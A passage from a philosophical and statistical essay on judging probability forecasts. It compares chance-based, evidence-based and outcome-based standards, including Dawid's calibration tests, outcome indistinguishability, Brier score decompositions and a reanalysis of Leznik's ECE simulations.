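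Cariani finds this reply incomplete. It may show that Pettigrew doesn't need the Principal Principle to justify Chance Dominance, but an argument can also fail because its premises are so close to the conclusion that no opponent would grant them. Cariani argues that accepting Chance Dominance means giving up part of ordinary decision theory. Bayesians normally hold that people should choose by their own credences. By Steph's own credences, keeping 0.9 has an expected score of 0.09, and switching to 0.4 has an expected score of 0.34. So he should keep 0.9 under the usual rule but switch under Chance Dominance. It is hard to see why we should follow Chance Dominance here unless we already believe that credences should defer to chances.

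Pettigrew accepts much of this. He has no answer to a sceptic who asks why anyone should care about objective chances. He can point out that people who violate Chance Dominance have a chance of 1 of doing worse in the long run, but the sceptic can ask why that chance matters either. He concludes that the rule belongs to "normative bedrock", meaning that some principle has to come first and this is a reasonable candidate.

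That reply seems adequate for a limited purpose. As the encyclopedia entry observes, the argument doesn't explain why we should defer to chances, but it does show how. Someone could defer much more weakly, for instance by being more confident of whichever of two events has the higher chance. Chance Dominance leads from a general respect for chances to matching them exactly. But it can't persuade someone who doubts that chances should guide credences, so it can't establish chance as a standard for forecasts on its own.

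Cariani's second objection, which matters more for scoring, is that the Principal Principle only rules out a combination of attitudes. Steph could repair the clash by lowering his credence in the shot to 0.4 or by giving up his certainty about the chance, and the principle doesn't determine which he should do. Chance Dominance requires him to prefer 0.4. Cariani's other example is Margot, whose evidence implies one set of chances although she is certain of a different set. Her credences about events fit the chances she believes in, so she satisfies the principle. But if the possible chances are the ones compatible with her evidence, Chance Dominance rules out her credences. Hájek and Lin similarly complain that Bayesians in general have shown little interest in which of two clashing credences is at fault.

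If Steph knows that the chance is 0.4, this objection is weaker, since giving up something he knows would be an odd way to become coherent. The verdict on Margot also seems right, because she ignores her evidence. But then the verdict depends on evidence, and the argument establishes more than the Principal Principle.

### Fit with the evidence

Evidentialism is the view that a person's credence in a proposition should match how strongly their total evidence supports it. Pettigrew describes it as the main rival of veritism. Bjelde (2021) argues that people who use evidence to define the scope of epistemology should treat evidential support, alongside truth, as a candidate for the field's fundamental value.

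Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson found a case in which being close to the truth and fitting the evidence seem to conflict. In their example, you know that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and your credences are 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. These add up to more than 1, so other credences dominate them, meaning they are closer to the truth however the coin lands. One such pair is 0.55 in heads and 0.45 in tails. But every pair that dominates yours has a credence in heads other than 0.7, the one number that your evidence supports. The sensible correction, 0.7 and 0.3, doesn't dominate, because if the coin lands tails its total squared error is 0.98 and yours is 0.65.

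Pettigrew (2013), in *Accuracy and Evidence*, considers several ways to fit evidence into an accuracy-based theory of credence, including treating a match with the evidence as a constraint on which credences a person may choose, or as a separate goal to weigh against accuracy. Pettigrew rejects these options and holds that accuracy is the only virtue a credence has. A veritist, who holds this view, has to derive respect for evidence from the pursuit of accuracy.

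Chance Dominance does this for the trick coin. At a chance of 0.7, your credences of 0.7 and 0.6 have an expected total error of 0.51, compared with 0.465 for 0.55 and 0.45, and 0.42 for 0.7 and 0.3, which is the lowest possible. So a veritist who accepts the rule can recommend the pair that fits the evidence.

Chance Dominance doesn't help the radiologist, though. If the growth is already malignant or benign, the possible chances are 100% and 0%. The higher of any two credences does better if the chance is 100%, and the lower does better if it is 0%, so Chance Dominance can't choose between 20%, 70% and 95%. A veritist can add that Hilary Greaves and David Wallace showed that planning to update by Bayes' rule has the highest expected accuracy by a person's existing credences. But this takes those existing credences for granted. A physician who starts from a 10% prior for breast cancer and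 one who starts from 0.2% can both plan well by their own credences and still end up with very different ones.

Pettigrew also argues, with more hesitation, that a person who has no evidence and cares only about the worst case should start with a credence of 50%, since 50% guarantees a Brier score of 0.25 and any other credence risks a higher one. This argument doesn't help in a clinic, where people have evidence about how common cancer is. An evidentialist can say that the evidence supported 0.2%, not 10%.

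Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024), in *Belief about Probability*, argue that a credence is a belief about evidential probability, the degree to which a body of evidence supports a proposition. Evidential probability differs from chance. Suppose a fair coin has been tossed to choose between a two-headed coin and a two-tailed one, and you haven't seen the result. The chance that the chosen coin will land heads is already 0 or 1, but the evidential probability is ½. The radiologist is in a similar position. On this view, a credence of 70% can be true or false like any other belief, which Hájek and Lin deny.

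Since a credence is true only relative to some evidence, its truth depends on whose evidence counts. Leznik would say that the radiologist's does. Buchanan and Dogramaci say that people should assess a credence by the evidence they have when they assess it. On their view, a pathologist who has seen a negative biopsy should call the radiologist's 70% false, even if it was rational after the scan. Their evidence-based theory can therefore lead people to judge a forecast against the outcome once the outcome is known. An earlier version of the theory, by Andrew Moon and Elizabeth Jackson, ties the belief to the evidence of the person who holds it, which fits Leznik's verdict better.

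Schwarz, in *Are credences beliefs about probability?*, rejects both versions. He thinks someone can be confident of a proposition, and bet on it, while judging that the evidence gives it a low probability. Such a person may be irrational, but we can understand their state of mind, which we couldn't do if being confident were the same as believing that the evidential probability is high. Rudolf Carnap thought that credences ideally match evidential support, and Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti disagreed. Schwarz points out that even Carnap treated the match as a requirement on credences, not a definition of them.

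This objection leaves the evidential standard intact, since an evaluator needs only the requirement. Finding the probability that the evidence supports is harder. Buchanan and Dogramaci rely on "ur-priors", which measure how plausible a proposition is before any evidence, but they leave open what determines these priors. They also allow that some evidence may support no precise probability. A one-off event, such as the outbreak of a particular war, has no past cases to supply a prior, and two careful people may never agree on what the evidence supports.

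### Being right by luck

Suppose Diana's shot goes in. Steph has a squared error of 0.01, and a friend who said 0.4 has 0.36. A veritist has to grant that Steph had the more accurate credence, but can add that he was irrational, just as buying a winning lottery ticket may have been a bad decision. On the chance and evidence standards, the made shot doesn't make Steph's credence any better, because it didn't change the chance or his evidence.

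A forecast can also meet these standards by luck. A spectator who knows nothing about basketball could draw 0.4 out of a hat and match the chance exactly. An evidentialist can object that the spectator's evidence didn't support 0.4. But if Steph, whose evidence does support 0.4, drew that number out of the hat, his credence would fit his evidence by accident. To deny him credit, an evaluator would have to consider how he arrived at the number.

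A forecaster can also have bad luck with the evidence. Suppose Diana has made 90 of her last 100 attempts, but an unnoticed injury has cut her chance to 0.4. A forecaster who relies on her record and says 0.9 has done nothing wrong by the evidential standard, but is as far from the chance as Steph was.

Philosophers have long tried to exclude lucky true beliefs from knowledge. One proposed condition, called safety, is that the person wouldn't hold the belief falsely. Hájek and Lin note that Bayesians have paid little attention to such conditions, and suggest as a first attempt that a high credence is safe if the proposition wouldn't be false when the person has that credence. Steph's 0.9 fails this test because the shot could easily have missed, but a credence of 0.9 in a shot whose chance really is 0.9 also fails, since one such shot in ten misses. A better test would be whether the forecaster's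 method tends to produce good numbers, and Hájek and Lin cite recent work by Jeffrey Dunn and Weng Hong Tang that develops theories of this kind for credences.

A veritist can get some of the same benefit by watching more shots. If Steph keeps saying 0.9 and his friend keeps saying 0.4, Steph gets the better total score only when more than 65% of the shots go in. If each shot has a 0.4 chance of going in, independently of the others, that happens 40% of the time with one shot and about 5% of the time with ten.

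## The case for judging by outcomes alone

A spectator can compare Steph with his friend by counting their baskets, without knowing the chance that any shot would go in. Dawid bases a standard for forecasts on such comparisons over a long series of events.

The idea grew out of medicine. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid*, Vovk and Shafer (2023) record that Dawid belonged to a group of statisticians and doctors who met twice a year to discuss how best to use diagnostic tests. When the group turned to probabilistic predictions, he began to ask when such numbers had anything to do with what a doctor wants to know. Dawid agrees with de Finetti that probability does not exist. He thinks "there's just data" and doesn't believe in a process that generated it, though many statisticians see their job as identifying that process.

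On this view, a forecast of 70% is an estimate of the outcome itself, the 0 or 1, rather than of a hidden risk. Dawid prefers to regard it this way in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). He later wrote that nobody should judge his forecasts by how close they are to the "objective" risks of individuals. Nobody can make that comparison because nobody knows those risks, and Dawid adds that "there are no such things!"

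### Four tests for a weather forecaster

Dawid's main example is a forecaster who appears on television every evening and announces the probability of rain for the next day. Let *q_i* be the forecast for day *i*, and let *y_i* be 1 if it rains that day and 0 if it doesn't. The days needn't be alike, and the forecaster may have different information on different evenings. The weakest test asks whether, over a long run of *N* days, the average forecast is close to the proportion of wet days:

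$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i.$$

Suppose it rains every second day. A forecaster who always says 50% passes this test, and so does one who says 100% before every wet day and 0% before every dry one. Both also pass the next test, ordinary calibration, which makes the same comparison among days that received the same forecast.

To separate them, Dawid lets the evaluator pick a set of days in advance, without looking at the weather or the forecaster's information. If the evaluator picks the odd-numbered days and all of them turn out to be wet, the person with the crystal ball passes, having said 100% for each, while the person who always says 50% fails.

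Choosing days in advance doesn't expose every kind of ignorance, though. In a different climate, each day might have an 80% chance of repeating the previous day's weather. In the long run, half the days would be wet, and so would half the odd-numbered days, half the Tuesdays, and half of any other endless list of dates. Someone who always says 50% would pass again, despite ignoring the most useful fact about the climate.

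Dawid's last test therefore lets the evaluator choose which days to count as they go by. The evaluator might count only Tuesdays that follow two wet days. To be fair to the forecaster, the choice can depend only on what the forecaster knew the evening before. The table shows how someone who always says 50% does in both climates.

| Test | Days compared | Rain every second day | Weather tends to persist |
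|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | All days | 50% wet: pass | 50% wet: pass |
| By stated probability | Days with the same forecast | 50% wet: pass | 50% wet: pass |
| Subset chosen in advance | Odd-numbered days | 100% wet: fail | 50% wet: pass |
| Subset chosen from the available information | Days after a wet day | 0% wet: fail | 80% wet: fail |

Dawid calls a series of forecasts valid relative to a body of information if the forecaster uses only that information and the forecasts pass the last test on every subset of them that an evaluator could choose using the same information.

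### Why forecasters expect to pass

Dawid's reason for imposing these tests is that forecasters' own beliefs imply that they will pass. Dawid proved this in 1982 for any coherent forecaster, meaning one whose probabilities obey the laws of probability. Let *s_i* be 1 if the evaluator includes day *i* in the test and 0 otherwise, and suppose the evaluator always decides by the evening before. If the evaluator never stops adding days, then

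$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i\,(y_i-q_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i} \to 0 \quad \text{as } k \to \infty,$$

with probability 1 according to the forecaster.

The proof treats the forecasts as a series of fair bets. On the evening before day *i*, the forecaster gives rain a probability of *q_i*, which is therefore the forecaster's expected value for *y_i*. So the difference *y_i* − *q_i* has an expected value of zero, whatever has happened so far and whatever rule the evaluator used to pick the day. Its variance is at most ¼. Dawid divides the difference on the *n*th chosen day by *n* and adds up the results. The variance of this sum is at most ¼(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), which is π²/24, or about 0.41. A standard theorem about fair games (martingales) then implies that the sum converges to a finite value, so the average difference shrinks to zero.

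The evaluator has to decide whether to include each day before seeing that day's weather. Otherwise they could pick only the dry days, and almost any forecaster would fail.

A forecaster who fails a test against outcomes can't dismiss it as someone else's standard, because the test uses the forecaster's own probabilities. Suppose that every day a forecaster names a temperature that they think the next day's maximum in Denver has an even chance of exceeding. To be coherent, the forecaster must treat the results like tosses of a fair coin. If the maximum exceeds the named temperature on 80 or more of 100 days, the forecaster gave that result a probability of less than one in a billion.

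The theorem also troubled Dawid. Real forecasters are often miscalibrated, and sensible ones know it, but a coherent forecaster has to give long-run miscalibration a probability of zero. A forecaster who notices that it rained on only 20% of the days given 30% can't coherently say 20% next time instead, because the 30% was already supposed to take the whole record into account. Giving miscalibration a probability of zero also conflicts with what Dennis Lindley named Cromwell's rule, that nobody should give a probability of zero to something that might happen. Dawid found a version of the rule compelling, and came to doubt that coherence should always take priority. He recommended that forecasters treat their own beliefs as a hospital treats diagnostic software, using them while they work and replacing them when they clearly fail.

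In a comment on Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane asked what finite run of days should persuade anyone that they are miscalibrated, since no finite run determines a limit. Dawid answered that one could choose in advance an event to which the forecasts give a tiny probability, such as a large gap over a long period, and doubt the forecasts if it happens. This is close to an ordinary significance test and has the same weakness, that someone must decide how small the probability has to be. Decades later, Dawid told Vovk and Shafer that a standard based on events of probability exactly 1 is "completely unachievable", and that he hadn't really meant it literally.

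### Forecasters who pass every test come to agree

The last test is so strict that it almost determines the forecasts. If two sets of forecasts are based on the same information and both are valid, the difference between them must shrink to zero as the days go on. Dawid calls this asymptotic identification.

Suppose Ann's forecast exceeds Bob's by more than 10 percentage points on infinitely many days. An evaluator with their information can work out both forecasts the evening before, and so can pick out exactly those days. For each forecaster who is valid, the proportion of wet days among them must match that forecaster's average forecast. But the two averages differ by at least 10 points, so at least one of them is not valid. The same argument works for a gap of any size.

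Dawid therefore gets something very like a right answer without assuming that one exists. Where one does exist, his tests lead to it. In Leznik's artificial clinic, a radiologist who sees a measurement *x* and reports the posterior σ(*kx*) passes every test with probability 1, because Leznik's simulation produces malignant growths at exactly that rate. Any other radiologist who relies on *x* alone and passes every test must eventually report the same probabilities. Although Dawid rejects closeness to a true risk as a standard, his tests would favour the same forecaster as that standard, given an endless series of biopsies.

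The identified number is right only for the information the forecasters used. One of Dawid's examples is the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, which sorts offenders into nine categories. If a forecaster knows only the category, valid forecasts must give everyone in it the same probability, the rate at which its members reoffend. A forecaster who knew more would have to give different numbers. Someone who believes the future is fully determined can accept this too. With complete information, every valid forecast would eventually approach 0% or 100%, but these forecasts would still average 40% across the cases that a less informed forecaster puts at 40%.

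### What the tests leave open

Valid forecasters have to agree only in the limit, so a forecaster could change any finite number of forecasts and still be valid. The radiologist could tell one patient 1% instead of 70% and still pass every test. As Dawid acknowledges, the result therefore doesn't give a definite risk for any single person. Leznik's standard does give one, at least to someone who has the posterior.

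The result also depends on how the evaluator arranges the cases. Days have a natural order, but if many students each sit many examinations and resit the ones they fail, an evaluator could arrange the results by student, by subject or by date. Dawid warns that different arrangements could lead to inconsistent requirements for the same forecasts.

The theorem also provides no method for producing valid forecasts, which may not exist. In 1985 David Oakes proved that no forecasting system can guarantee calibration for every possible sequence of weather, and Dawid supported the conclusion in a published reply. For any fixed system that turns past weather into a forecast, there is a possible climate that is dry whenever the forecast chance of rain is 50% or more and wet whenever it is less. An evaluator who knows the system can work out each forecast in advance and list the two kinds of day separately.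 At least one of the lists is infinite, and every forecast on it is wrong by 50 percentage points or more.

This doesn't contradict the theorem of 1982, because a coherent forecaster gives such a climate a probability of zero. Real weather doesn't respond to forecasts either, so Oakes's result is a reason to expect no guarantees, and not a reason to expect failure. (Forecasters who choose their numbers partly at random can get around it, as the theorem of Foster and Vohra shows.)

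Dawid imagines assessing the risk that a prisoner, Cain, will commit a violent act if released on parole. He would state the odds at which he was willing to bet. Other people could then check his past forecasts against outcomes in suitably chosen groups, and if he passed a set of these tests, they could have some limited confidence in his forecast for Cain. The more he takes into account about Cain, the harder the tests are to pass. He might therefore consider only a few simple characteristics, and he suggests that for court cases the law could specify which ones.

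### Seidenfeld's objections

Teddy Seidenfeld, in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985), argued that calibration is a poor standard. In the long run, every coherent forecaster who gets feedback is certain of being calibrated, so calibration gives no reason to prefer one coherent opinion to another. In the short run, rewarding forecasters for calibration encourages them to hide what they know.

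For example, suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 90% on Monday and 10% on Tuesday, and that the two days are independent. The table gives the results the forecaster should expect from reporting these numbers honestly and from saying 50% on both days.

| Forecasts | Expected ECE | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.09 | 0.25 |

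The honest forecasts fall in separate bins with one day in each. A single day is either wet or dry, so a 90% forecast always has some calibration error. The hedged forecasts share a bin, and their calibration error is zero if exactly one of the two days is wet, which has an 82% chance of happening. A forecaster paid by ECE should therefore forecast 50% for both days.

Seidenfeld's point about the long run applies to forecasters looking ahead. It matters less to an evaluator looking back, since two forecasters who had the same information and kept disagreeing can't both have passed every test, however sure each was beforehand. The short-run problem is serious for anyone who awards prizes for calibration. But the Brier score also uses only forecasts and outcomes, and it ranks the honest forecaster first. Someone who wants to judge by outcomes can therefore accept the short-run problem as an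 objection to scoring by calibration, and use a proper score such as the Brier score instead.

### Telling real outcomes from simulated ones

Dawid's strictest test requires an endless sequence and every possible way of choosing days. Computer scientists have developed a version that allows some error and uses a limited set of tests. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) uses the forecasts to simulate outcomes. If the forecast for a patient is 70%, the simulation records a malignant growth with 70% probability. The forecasts are good if nobody can tell the simulated outcomes from the real ones.

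More exactly, a test *A* takes a case *x* and an outcome, and answers 1 or 0. Let *y* be the real outcome and *ỹ* the simulated one. A forecaster satisfies outcome indistinguishability, for a given class of tests and a tolerance ε, if every test *A* in the class satisfies

$$\bigl|\Pr[A(x,y)=1]-\Pr[A(x,\tilde y)=1]\bigr| \le \varepsilon.$$

The forecaster who gave all 419 findings in the breast scans of Almeida and colleagues a probability of 40.1% had an ECE of zero. Suppose one test outputs 1 if the growth is malignant. It does so for 40.1% of the real outcomes and, on average, 40.1% of the simulated ones, so it doesn't distinguish them. Another test outputs 1 if the growth is malignant and the finding is in subcategory 4C. It does so for 88 real cases (21.0%) but only about 46 simulated ones (10.9%), so this forecaster fails at a tolerance of five percentage points. The forecaster who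 gave each finding the malignancy rate of its subcategory passes both tests.

Dwork and colleagues define four levels of access and illustrate them with a medical board that audits a program for predicting five-year survival. At the lowest level, the board sees only patients' files and outcomes, and the outcomes are either all real or all simulated. With sample access, it also sees the program's prediction for each of these patients. With oracle access, it can get predictions for any other patient, for example to see how changing one detail in a file affects the prediction. With code access, it can read the program's code.

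The two lower levels correspond to standards that already existed in research on algorithmic fairness. Passing without access to the predictions is equivalent to multiaccuracy, which requires the average forecast to match the event rate in each of a collection of possibly overlapping subgroups. Passing with sample access is equivalent to multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum introduced in 2018. A multicalibrated forecaster is approximately calibrated within every subgroup in the collection. For example, about 70% of older patients given a 70% forecast have the disease, and the same is true of patients with a family history.

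Multicalibration deals with a common defect of ordinary calibration. Gopalan and Hu describe a model that is calibrated over a whole population but not for patients with an unusual medical history, who are too few to affect the overall figure. If the collection of subgroups is rich enough, a multicalibrated forecaster also does about as well as the best member of a comparison class on many different loss functions at once.

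It resembles Dawid's last test, except that the evaluator has to list the subgroups beforehand. In return, Dwork and colleagues can guarantee that some forecaster passes, whatever process produces the outcomes. Oakes ruled out that guarantee for Dawid's version. Theirs is possible because they assume that the process stays the same, so it can't react to the forecasts as the contrary climate does. With sample access, the passing forecaster need not be much more complicated than the tests. If each test is a circuit of size *s*, a circuit of order *s*/ε² is enough.

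Oracle and code access are far more demanding. The forecaster's size may then grow exponentially as ε shrinks, and Dwork and colleagues show that very rapid growth is unavoidable under plausible assumptions about computation. They conclude that where courts use risk scores, auditors should be able to query the program itself, because a list of its past predictions doesn't let them run equally strict tests.

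### Probabilities that nobody could compute

Dwork and colleagues also describe a world without randomness that counts against using *p\*(x)* as the target. Half of all individuals are certain to have the outcome and the other half are certain not to, but no efficient procedure can tell the two halves apart noticeably better than guessing. For example, if *x* is an encrypted message containing a single 0 or 1, a forecaster might have to state the probability that the message is a 1. The encrypted text fixes the answer, so *p\*(x)* is always 0 or 1, but without the key, the best anyone can do is say 50% every time.

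Each of these forecasts is wrong by 50 points if judged by its closeness to *p\*(x)*, the largest error a forecast of 50% can have. They are excellent by the standard of outcome indistinguishability, since no test that runs in a reasonable time can tell the real bits from coin tosses. The second verdict seems fairer. Leznik argued that a forecaster should state what the evidence supports, and in his clinic anyone can work that out with a short formula. But it is hard to blame a forecaster for failing to report the posterior when no feasible calculation leads to it from the evidence.

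The two standards coincide if the evaluator has unlimited tests. Hu, Peale and Reingold (2022) note in *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* that the largest gap any test can find then equals the average distance between the forecasts and *p\**. The test that finds this gap outputs 1 for positive outcomes where the forecast is too low and for negative outcomes where the forecast is too high. To run it, an evaluator must already know whether each forecast is above or below *p\**, which for encrypted messages requires having the key.

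Evaluators who lack such knowledge have to decide which mistakes they most want to catch. Hu and colleagues discuss a self-driving car that must judge whether something is blocking the road. Missing a parked vehicle is much worse than missing some leaves, so the evaluator can concentrate on tests that involve large obstacles. A forecaster whose average distance from *p\** is 0.2, but whose largest error on the chosen tests is only 0.01, may be preferable to one who scores 0.1 on both measures. Adding tests also requires few extra cases. In a bound that Hu and colleagues quote from the earlier work, the number of cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests, so squaring the number of tests at most doubles the number of cases. Halving the tolerance multiplies the number of cases by at least 16.

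The case for judging by outcomes alone doesn't depend on Dawid's belief that individual risks don't exist. Dwork and colleagues allow nature to have probabilities, but point out that outcomes can't show whether those are all 0 and 1 or something in between. Gopalan and Hu treat *p\** as the truth, but they still have to work from outcomes. For everyday evaluation, it makes little difference whether *p\** doesn't exist or just can't be known, because either way no one can compare a forecast with it.

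### Calibration where it affects decisions

Höltgen takes Dawid's approach further, without the infinite sequence or the fixed process behind the data. On Höltgen's account, every probability is the output of a method someone has built to predict how many events will occur. Höltgen objects that Dawid never makes clear why calibration on future cases matters, or which sets of cases it should hold on, and answers both questions by looking at decisions.

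Suppose someone loses 1 unit of wellbeing by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 3 units by going without one on a wet day. They should carry it whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 25%. Take 100 days, 60 with a forecast of 10% and 40 with a forecast of 50%, and suppose the forecasts are calibrated, so that 6 of the first group and 20 of the second are wet. By following the rule, the person loses 18 units on the first group and 20 on the second, a total of 38. They would have lost 74 by always carrying the umbrella and 78 by never carrying it. They could have calculated all three totals in advance from the forecasts alone. The totals are the same whether the weather was random or fully determined.

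Höltgen proves that people can predict their total gain or loss exactly if the forecasts are calibrated on each set of events that matter equally to them. Ordinary calibration is useful for rain because most people care about getting wet about equally every day. If the value of an umbrella also depended on the wind, they would need forecasts calibrated separately for windy and calm days.

All this depends on forecasts staying calibrated, which nobody can know beforehand. Höltgen partly addresses this worry by showing that if a method's forecasts are 20 points too high on average over a large population of cases, at most 0.4% of the possible samples of 500 cases would show an average error below 5 points. So a good record is rarely misleading, provided that the past cases resemble a random sample from the population that includes the future ones. That condition may not hold if a hospital changes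 its scanner or starts to see different patients.

The reassurance is also weaker for someone who faces a single serious choice. Höltgen's example is choosing a treatment for breast cancer, where there are too few comparable decisions to expect the forecasts to be calibrated on them. A method's good record still gives some reason to rely on its next forecast, but Höltgen thinks it may be sensible to be more averse to risk in such cases than when deciding whether to take an umbrella.

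## Whether outcomes favour the wrong forecaster or only add noise

Dawid's tests compare forecasts only with outcomes. Leznik objects that such comparisons can rank an overconfident forecaster above one who states the posterior probability. Whether this happens depends partly on the score, but mostly on where the evaluator's 0s and 1s come from.

### What the Brier score estimates

Suppose each outcome is a draw from the conditional probability, so that a patient with *p\** = 0.70 has a 70% chance of a positive biopsy. Suppose also that the forecaster knows only *x*. The error of a forecast, *q* − *Y*, is the sum of *q* − *p\** and *p\** − *Y*. Squaring it gives

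$$(q-Y)^2=(q-p^*)^2+2(q-p^*)(p^*-Y)+(Y-p^*)^2.$$

Among patients with the same *x*, *q* and *p\** are fixed and *Y* averages *p\**, so the middle term averages zero. Averaging over all patients then leaves

$$E\bigl[(q-Y)^2\bigr]=E\bigl[(q-p^*)^2\bigr]+E\bigl[(Y-p^*)^2\bigr].$$

This is the identity that applied to Diana's shot, now averaged over cases with different probabilities. The last term equals the average of *p\**(1 − *p\**), which, as Gopalan and Hu point out, doesn't depend on the forecasts. So the forecaster whose forecasts are closer to *p\** in mean squared distance always has the better expected Brier score, even though the evaluator never sees *p\**.

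Log loss works the same way. Write *H*(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*) for the entropy, which is the expected log loss of someone who states the true probability. Then

$$E[\text{log loss}]=E\bigl[H(p^*)\bigr]+E\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,q)\bigr].$$

For a patient with *p\** = 0.70, the first term is 0.611, and a forecast of 95% adds a KL divergence of 0.324. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) define such a divergence for every proper scoring rule, as the extra expected penalty for stating *q* when the probability is *p*. This divergence is never negative, so no forecast can score better than *p\** on average under a proper scoring rule.

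Lai, Gross and Shen (2011), in *Evaluating probability forecasts*, turned this into a method for comparing real forecasters. Subtracting one forecaster's Brier score from another's cancels the noise term and leaves an estimate of how much farther one was from the true probabilities. They applied the method to the US National Weather Service's rain forecasts for Queens, New York, from June 2007 to March 2009. Forecasts made one day ahead had a Brier score of 0.125, and those made two days ahead were worse by 0.021, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.011 to 0.031. The 0.125 could be mostly noise or mostly error, but the 0.021 estimates how much farther the two-day forecasts were from the true probabilities of rain, even though those probabilities are unknown.

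### How large the noise is

A language model can answer the same question many times, sometimes correctly and sometimes not. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare two ways of testing an estimate of the model's chance of answering a question correctly. One scores the estimate against a single answer, marked 1 if correct and 0 if not. The other scores it against the success rate over many answers. They prove that the expected Brier scores differ by exactly the variance of the single mark.

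Their results also show how large that variance can be. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the mean squared difference between a single mark and the success rate was 0.035 for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, 0.054 for Qwen3-8B and 0.024 for gpt-oss-20b. An estimator they trained to predict success rates had errors of 0.037, 0.047 and 0.022 for the same three models. Scoring it against single answers would therefore have roughly doubled its apparent error. It would have added the same amount to every other estimator's score, so on average their order would not have changed.

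On a given set of cases, though, the noise doesn't cancel perfectly. *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error* (2021) studies forecasts of quantities that evaluators see only through noisy proxies. It warns that this noise may make the better of two forecasts much harder to identify in a finite sample.

This assumes that the forecaster knows nothing beyond *x*. Someone who reads the language model's answer before rating it may notice a mistake and forecast 0%, which will score better than the success rate once the answer is marked. A radiologist who has also seen a genetic test can beat *p\**(*x*) in the same way. In both cases the outcomes rightly favour the forecaster who knows more.

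### Why ECE and SMECE approach the same value

The corresponding result for calibration needs only one step. If forecasts depend only on *x*, then *x* also determines which bin each case falls in. Within a bin,

$$E[Y\mid \text{bin } b]=E\bigl[E[Y\mid X]\,\big|\,\text{bin } b\bigr]=E\bigl[p^*(X)\mid \text{bin } b\bigr].$$

So the fraction of positive outcomes in a bin and the mean posterior in that bin have the same expected value. With enough cases, both settle on it. ECE compares the forecasts with the first and SMECE compares them with the second, so for fixed bins both measures approach

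$$\sum_b w_b\,\bigl|E[q\mid b]-E[p^*\mid b]\bigr|,$$

where *w_b* is the share of cases that fall in bin *b*. For a forecaster who states the posterior, this is zero.

A posterior and an outcome can be different objects and still agree on average. If the event happens in 70% of the cases with a posterior of 0.70, the posterior matches the outcome frequency exactly, and a posterior without this property would be wrong. Leznik argues at one point that such a match is possible only if "the label and the outcome are the same object". But elsewhere in the same paper he accepts that agreement on average is enough, writing that when outcomes are draws from the posterior, the ECE of a model that outputs the posterior tends to zero as the sample grows.

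### Leznik's experiments

Leznik's experiments nevertheless show ECE converging to the wrong value. He chose measurements *x* uniformly between −3 and 3, sorted forecasts into ten equal bins, and compared five models. One outputs the posterior σ(*kx*), and the others are overconfident, underconfident, biased upwards or random.

At *k* = 2, he ran 500 simulations at each of five sample sizes, from 500 to 10,000 cases. The posterior-matching model's mean ECE stayed at about 0.115, while its standard deviation fell from 0.0062 to 0.0013 as the sample size grew. The overconfident model's ECE stayed at about 0.039. In 1,000 further simulations with 1,000 cases each, the posterior-matching model never had a lower ECE than the overconfident one.

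These results come from how the labels were set. The paper describes the outcome as a draw from the posterior, but the labels behind the ECE results are thresholded posteriors, equal to 1 whenever *x* ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise.

It is possible to work out his figures exactly. Consider any model that forecasts σ(*mx*), with *m* positive. One of the bin edges is at 50%, so each bin contains only 0s or only 1s, and ECE is simply the average distance between forecast and label:

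$$\frac{1}{3}\int_0^3 \bigl(1-\sigma(mx)\bigr)\,dx=\frac{\ln 2-\ln(1+e^{-3m})}{3m}.$$

The expression gives 0.1151 for the posterior-matching model (*m* = 2) and 0.0385 for the overconfident model (*m* = 6). Both values agree with the simulations. The expression keeps falling as *m* grows, so the best model by this test would assign a 1 a probability of 100% for every positive *x* and 0% for every negative *x*. That model should score best on these labels, because *x* determines every label and the probability of a 1 is therefore always 0 or 1.

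The table shows the results if the outcomes are instead drawn from the posterior. By the argument above, the ECE limits are then the SMECE values that Leznik reports. The Brier scores are expected values calculated from the models' formulas.

| Model | Forecast | ECE, thresholded labels | ECE limit, drawn outcomes | Brier score, thresholded labels | Brier score, drawn outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
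| Posterior-matching | σ(2*x*) | 0.115 | 0 | 0.032 | 0.083 |
| Overconfident | σ(6*x*) | 0.039 | 0.077 | 0.011 | 0.095 |
| Underconfident | σ(0.8*x*) | 0.253 | 0.138 | 0.079 | 0.104 |
| Biased upwards | σ(2*x*) + 0.15, at most 1 | 0.144 | 0.097 | 0.050 | 0.098 |
| Random | Any number from 0 to 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

ECE and the Brier score both rank the posterior-matching model first with drawn outcomes, but the overconfident model first with thresholded labels. Changing the score therefore doesn't solve the problem, since even the Brier score, which is strictly proper, gives the wrong ranking. SMECE avoids this only because Leznik computes it from the posteriors. If it were computed from the thresholded labels, it would be identical to ECE and give the same wrong ranking.

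In Leznik's paper, ECE ranked pairs of models correctly only 40% of the time at *k* = 0.5, which is worse than guessing. At this setting the posteriors lie between 18% and 82%, far from the thresholded labels of 0 and 1, and the posterior-matching model had an ECE of 0.329, worse than the random model's 0.256. The value of *x* determines every thresholded label, contrary to Leznik's explanation that thresholding gives outcomes of about 50/50 regardless of *x*.

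The 40% also depends on which ranking counts as correct. Leznik puts the posterior-matching model first, then the overconfident and underconfident models as a tie, then the biased one and the random one. SMECE itself ranks only nine of the ten pairs correctly at *k* = 0.5, because it gives the biased model a lower error (0.150) than the overconfident one (0.177). With drawn outcomes and enough cases, ECE would rank the same nine correctly.

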